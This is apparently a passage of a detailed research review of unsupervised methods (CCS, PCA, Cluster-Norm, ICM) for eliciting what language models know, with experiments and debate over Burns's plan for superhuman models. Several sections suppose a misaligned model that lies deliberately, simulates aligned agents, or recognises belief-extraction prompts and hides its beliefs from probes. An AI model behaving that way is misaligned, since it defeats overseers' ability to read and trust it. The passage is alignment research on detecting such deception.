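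In the fifth experiment, CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. A few months earlier, Scott Emmons had pointed out that in the original results, PCA on contrast pairs reached roughly 97–98% of the performance of CCS, and had concluded that most of the performance came from the contrast pairs.

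Farquhar and colleagues say that PCA ignores consistency entirely, and infer that future methods with different motivations may behave like the present ones. But the two methods are less different than this suggests. Suppose a direction gives the halves of a pair the scores X and Y. After normalisation both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

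where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore rewards both properties without anyone having asked it to. The agreement between the methods is good evidence that the special loss adds little, but weaker evidence about methods that use other properties of truth.

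Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS tends towards prominent features. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each of its two penalties alone. On Amazon reviews, the confidence loss alone gave 94% accuracy, about the same as full CCS, while the consistency loss alone gave 67%. The confidence loss pushes a probe towards high-variance directions, because large differences in the activations make extreme probabilities easier to reach. It therefore makes CCS behave more like PCA, as well as discouraging answers of 0.5.

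### How far the criticism extends

When they presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar et al. were over 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. They expected capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and other agents, and these beliefs to be about as consistent as the model's own. They admitted that they had struggled to demonstrate this. In one unpublished test, they looked for probes that had learned the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but found mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of the researchers were still 90–95% confident in the hypothesis after the test, though less confident than before.

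Evidence from more realistic data supports the claim about prominence. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1, using political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the predictions of every method except combinations of many PCA probes matched political leaning better. A probe trained with labels on an easier task failed in the same way, so the problem does not come only from avoiding human labels.

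Some distractions also mattered more than others. Canavan and colleagues gave the model correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added an irrelevant feature to some of them. A character's agreement with a solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more prominent to the model, but they did not measure prominence separately, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

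### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues developed Cluster-Norm in 2024 to remove distracting features before training a probe. They average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. This should cancel out whatever depends on which half is true, but keep what the halves share, such as the word "Banana". They group the pairs by these averages, then normalise the "Yes" and "No" versions separately within each group.

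If one group contains only Banana reviews, the troublesome exclusive-or depends on nothing but the label within that group, so normalisation removes it. On Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on sentiment considerably for CCS, but helped PCA only with the random words:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
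| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

Cluster-Norm barely changed the gaps between prompts on CommonClaim. Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates. Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their data, and it did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

Normalisation can also remove truth. If the correct answer to every training question is "Yes", all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false, so subtracting each set's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in the final word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues had used only balanced training sets, and shows that imbalance can make CCS fail. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA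 did much worse after training only on correct maths solutions but, surprisingly, were not harmed by training only on incorrect ones. Cluster-Norm could worsen this problem, because each cluster then needs a balance of answers.

Schouten and Bloem instead try to find all the features that distinguish the halves of a pair. If the halves have opposite values along a direction, the values cancel when their activations are added. The method therefore looks for directions along which the sums vary much less than the activations themselves. This is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra with an exact solution. The solution is a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the halves contrast along it.

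The calculation removes the dependence on random seeds. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy over 30 seeds, while two versions of the new method gave 82% and 73%. The eigenvalues also show when a dataset fails to isolate a single feature. One eigenvalue stood out for Amazon reviews, but two did for COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects. The top direction in COPA separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best CCS probe.

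Schouten and Bloem worked out what the top direction represented by reading the examples with the most extreme values, and checked the second direction against the correct answers. They could see from the eigenvalues that there was more than one candidate, but not which one was truth. If a dataset contains one dominant feature unrelated to truth, a single large eigenvalue could be mistaken for success.

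## Burns's proposed route to superhuman models

Burns did not expect CCS in its published form to find what GPT-n believes, and he gives three reasons in the last part of *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*. The method was not yet reliable, though this worried him little because he saw it as a prototype. GPT-n might also know a great deal without its activations representing whether a particular sentence is true. If they did represent this, they would presumably also represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that instead.

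Burns answers the two more serious worries with a chain of hypotheses. He hypothesizes that GPT-n will represent whether a statement is true, even when no human knows, and that it will have only a few truth-like features. A search like CCS could then list those features, and a few bits of information would be enough to identify which one is the model's own belief. He calls this a rough sketch and expects some of it to be wrong.

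### Whether GPT-n will represent the truth

Burns uses MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and other games on its own, to illustrate the worry about language. MuZero has superhuman concepts of good play, but nothing connects them to English sentences. Similarly, GPT-n might understand chemistry better than any chemist, but its activations might not mark whether a sentence about a drug is true or false.

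Burns replies with a thought experiment in which someone has a set of very hard questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't, together with the correct answers. They put these in a prompt as examples and add a new question of the same kind. Burns predicts that GPT-n will answer it correctly, because a good predictor that has seen a run of correct answers should predict another. To do this, the model has to infer that the writer gets such questions right. Burns therefore expects it to represent truth for the same reason that models represent tone.

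Nobody has the answers for such a prompt. In practice, Burns would use a prompt suggesting that a truthful superhuman speaker might have written the text, or adjust GPT-n's training. He thinks it is much easier to get a model to represent whether a statement is true than to get it to output that judgment, and a probe needs only the representation. But this makes the feature depend on the prompt, since ordinary text gives GPT-n little reason to predict superhuman accuracy. One reader suspected that GPT-n would instead represent the worldview of the most accurate human authors. A probe for that worldview could answer new questions but would miss any error those authors share. Burns agreed that this was likely by default in many settings, but thought there would be enough exceptions for his purposes.

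Paul Christiano considered this the weakest part of the plan. He accepted the prediction about the worked examples but again questioned how simply a model encodes truth. If the encoding is linear, honest answers are much simpler than the ways of cheating described in the report on eliciting latent knowledge. But he saw no clear reason why knowledge that people lack should take such a simple form, especially once training no longer ties a model's beliefs to human text. He wanted to see the methods tried on systems such as Go-playing models, which are not trained on text, and Burns said he was working on that.

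Christiano still gave the hypothesis better than even odds, at least for some time past human level. Burns put its probability at about 75–80%. Most of his confidence came from his qualification that GPT-n will either represent truth in this way or be easy to modify so that it does. The qualification makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but less useful, because researchers who modify a model need a way to tell whether the modification has worked.

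Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge stays readable as questions get harder. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give untruthful answers in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers generalised from easy examples to hard ones, and from truthful contexts to untruthful ones, whether or not they were trained with labels. However, the researchers knew the answers to the hard examples too.

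### How many truth-like features there are

Burns expects the number of candidates to be small. On a random question, it may help GPT-n to work out whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so, but it would rarely help to work out whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. Burns usually imagines one to three bits of uncertainty at this stage, or two to eight candidates, and says that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

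One commenter constructed a case with far more consistent directions. Suppose the activations have d dimensions and the model stores d facts, each on its own axis. A true statement of the first fact is 1 on the first axis and 0 on the others, and its negation is −1 on the first axis and 0 on the others. Any direction whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 then gives each statement a value of 1 or −1 and its negation the opposite value, so all 2^d such directions are perfectly consistent.

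With d = 3 there are eight such directions. The direction (1, 1, 1) puts all three true statements on the positive side, and (−1, −1, −1) puts them all on the negative side. Each of the other six puts truths and falsehoods on the same side. For example, (1, −1, 1) groups the negation of the second fact with the other two truths. Farquhar et al. had proved only that probes with arbitrary answers exist, but in this example such probes can even be linear.

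The commenter doubted that real networks store each fact separately, but expected them to store groups of facts, such as the claims Democrats accept and Republicans reject. A network could then obtain the truth by combining the groups with the right signs. With a few hundred groups, there would be 2 to the power of a few hundred possible combinations of signs.

Another reader objected that a network can't hold exponentially many features, because its parameters limit how much it can encode. The reader estimated that this limit grows roughly as d² log d. For d = 1,000 that is about 7 million, ignoring constants, while 2^1,000 has 302 digits. The commenter replied that by "feature" they meant any direction with a low CCS loss, and the limit doesn't apply to directions. Both counts can be right, but the larger one matters more for Burns's plan, because CCS searches over directions and can't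 reject a combination that the model never uses.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested how many good directions exist in practice. Roger ran CCS repeatedly and required each new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, an idea from Nora Belrose. Twenty successive probes on UnifiedQA had almost the same accuracy, and excluding the first direction only reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%. Since combinations of good directions were often good too, Roger estimated that it would take at least 20 bits to single out one direction.

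Burns was not convinced that these were different features in the sense he cared about. If true statements lie near (1, 1, …, 1) and false ones near (−1, −1, …, −1), every coordinate separates them, and all the resulting probes give the same answers. He was encouraged by another of Roger's findings, that removing a single direction, the one from the average false statement to the average true one, reduced both CCS and probes trained with labels to chance accuracy. However, a reader showed with artificial data that this can happen even when two separate dimensions each predict the label.

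Roger's data cannot show how many features differ in function, because Roger used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On such easy questions, the truth and human opinion rarely differ. Counting these features would require comparing the probes on questions that people get wrong.

Farquhar et al. doubted the hypothesis because they expected models to simulate many other agents, some of which could also be superhuman. A misaligned model might have a very good model of an aligned one. It might also simulate a near-copy of itself that is wrong only about the point in question, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. They found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from that of simulated agents, but could not think of a way to search for the difference. They had also struggled to find simulated beliefs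 in existing models, so the idea remains a conjecture, like Burns's.

### Listing the candidates

To list the features, Burns would find one with CCS, then look for another with a low loss whose answers are uncorrelated with the first's, and so on. Roger's experiment is similar but only requires the directions to be orthogonal, and probes with orthogonal directions can still give identical answers.

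Requiring uncorrelated answers could exclude the feature the search is meant to find. Suppose people are right about 90% of a balanced set of questions and GPT-n is right about all of them. The features for human opinion and the model's belief then agree on 90% of the questions, a correlation of 0.8. If the search finds human opinion first and then accepts only uncorrelated features, it will miss the model's belief. Burns would have to relax the requirement or choose questions on which he expects the two to differ.

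CCS also does not reliably find directions that stay consistent on new questions. A probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.2, since (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2. Roger found that trained probes sometimes did worse than this on test questions. Their accuracy stayed high because averaging the two halves of a pair often gives the right answer even when one half is badly wrong. Burns replied that he cared more about accuracy, and that one could include the superhuman questions in the training data because CCS needs no labels. This is a fair defence of CCS as a classifier, but the larger plan uses low loss to decide which directions are candidates.

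### Picking out the model's own belief

Burns thinks narrowing the choice to a few bits might solve almost the whole problem. He offers two ways to supply the remaining bits without labels.

He credits the simpler one to Beth Barnes. Suppose the search has found two features, one representing what a human would say and the other what GPT-n believes. Researchers would then give the model questions that only a superhuman system could answer. The human feature should be near 50/50, because people don't know the answers, while the model's belief should be confidently true or false.

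A reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant information. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The reader agreed that this "might just work". Choosing such questions would not rule out a simulated superhuman agent of the kind Farquhar et al. describe, because that agent would be confident too. It also conflicts with Burns's suggestion to train on the superhuman questions, because the CCS confidence loss would then push the human feature away from 50/50 on those questions.

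Burns's other test is for a model that represents both its own belief and what a misaligned AI system would say, when researchers have found the two features but don't know which is which. The misaligned system lies exactly when the two disagree. Burns supposes that it must lie deliberately, or that researchers can force the model's simulation of it to do so, and that its representations will then contain some trace of the lie. Researchers would train a separate predictor of the disagreements on each candidate's representations. The candidate whose representations predict the disagreements better is the one that corresponds to the misaligned system.

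This requires the two sets of representations to be separable within the same network, and Burns does not explain how to separate them. An honest system might also keep track of what a liar would say, which would weaken the contrast. Burns adds that the simulated system would probably not be aware of the test. A reader thought that a model that understood its situation would recognise such prompts as attempts to extract its beliefs and would hide those beliefs. Burns had excluded that case by assuming that GPT-n does not obscure its activations.

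Readers proposed further constraints. One was that a feature that marks "P" and "if P, then Q" as true should also mark "Q" as true. A more intelligent system should make fewer mistakes of this kind, so a superhuman model's beliefs should satisfy this constraint more often than its representation of human opinion does. The commenter who had counted 2^d directions suggested a way to avoid choosing among features. Researchers would flag an input if any prominent and consistent feature separates it from inputs that are obviously good. This would catch everything the model believes is bad, provided that its belief is among the features, but it would also raise false alarms whenever some other feature separates a harmless input from the obviously good ones.

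### Mutual predictability as an extra constraint

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took up the idea of adding constraints, with Burns as a co-author. They agree with Farquhar et al. that many prominent features satisfy simple consistency. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), adds the requirement that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. It gives a set of labels the score

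score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where each probability is the one the model assigns to a label after reading the other labelled examples, and α sets the balance, usually starting at 50. Contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct.

Finding the best labels exactly would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

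1. Label eight examples at random and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical connection to examples that already have labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives for that pair and keep the best-scoring one.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.
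6. Repeat, revisiting earlier labels as well, and finally fine-tune the model on the result.

If a change lowers the score by 5, ICM accepts it 61% of the time at T = 10 but less than 1% of the time at T = 1. So it can escape bad early guesses, and it becomes stricter later.

In the main tests, the model judged whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were correct, whether solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were correct, and which of two chatbot replies from the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the others. The accuracies in per cent were:

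| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K verification | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels are the correct answers for the first two tasks and single human judgements for Alpaca. ICM has one advantage over CCS in this comparison, because it fine-tunes the whole model while CCS only fits a probe. But CCS was given its best layer and its better sign, and still scored at least ten points lower. ICM doesn't need to choose a sign, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which already mean something to the model.

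Consistency again contributed less than its prominence in the argument suggests. Removing it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, although on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to mutual predictability. ICM also relies on the model's output probabilities, which Burns excluded in 2022. The TruthfulQA result shows that a method based on outputs can overcome many common misconceptions, at least when the correct answers are widely known.

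ICM cannot find a concept that isn't prominent to the model. When Wen and colleagues chose to count poems mentioning the sun as better but didn't tell the model, ICM did no better than chance. They also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. The chatbot matched a version trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code, although another reward model gave the scores. Wen and colleagues say in a shorter account, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that people must still supply a task description or a set of principles.

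In the experiment closest to Burns's problem, the task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators were about 60% accurate, while ICM reached 80%, about the same as training on the correct answers. The method drew out an ability that the annotators lacked. However, the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers were already known to some people.

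*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a small extension that resembles Burns's last step, except that people supply the missing information. ICM first predicts how different groups answer opinion surveys. A person then answers the four questions on which ICM is least confident, and ICM runs again with those answers fixed. This clearly improved accuracy for the three groups with the worst results, especially Nigeria, but made no significant difference for the others. A few labels can therefore be enough to redirect a search, but only if someone knows the answers.

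### Three challenges to unsupervised methods

Canavan and colleagues argue that good results on standard benchmarks may be misleading because these datasets have three convenient properties: no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these properties. They tested unsupervised methods as well as probes trained with labels on an easier task, hoping the probes would generalise to harder tasks.

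They also tested prominence outside political statements by asking Llama 3.1 whether online comments were sexually explicit, using comments that were also labeled for toxicity. For every method except bootstrapped prompting, the predictions matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels examples, then labels them again with its first labels included in the prompt.

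The test of imbalanced data used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of irrelevant features such as length.

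The third challenge bears directly on Barnes's test. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) ÷ Var(all scores)

with equal weight on the two kinds of question. If the maths scores are all 1 or −1 and the political scores are all 0, the result is 1. If both kinds of score are spread equally between 1 and −1, it is 0.5. Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths, but none of those without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS had largely learned to tell maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting came to label every liberal opinion as correct. Barnes's test relies on a probe for human opinion being undecided where people have no answer, and these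 methods did not show that kind of restraint.

Canavan and colleagues also tried averaging many probes and combining CCS with labels from an easier task. Both sometimes helped, but no technique reliably did well on all three challenges. They did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. They used bootstrapped prompting as a stand-in for ICM because it often produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

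Neither they nor Wen and colleagues tested questions beyond human knowledge. Both scored their methods against known answers, and the political opinions have no correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method could therefore fail unnoticed in real use, for example when used to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people can't see. A commenter under Burns's post had suggested a way to test for this in advance. Researchers could collect scientific claims that are undecided but likely to be settled soon, record a probe's answers now, and score them once the results are in.
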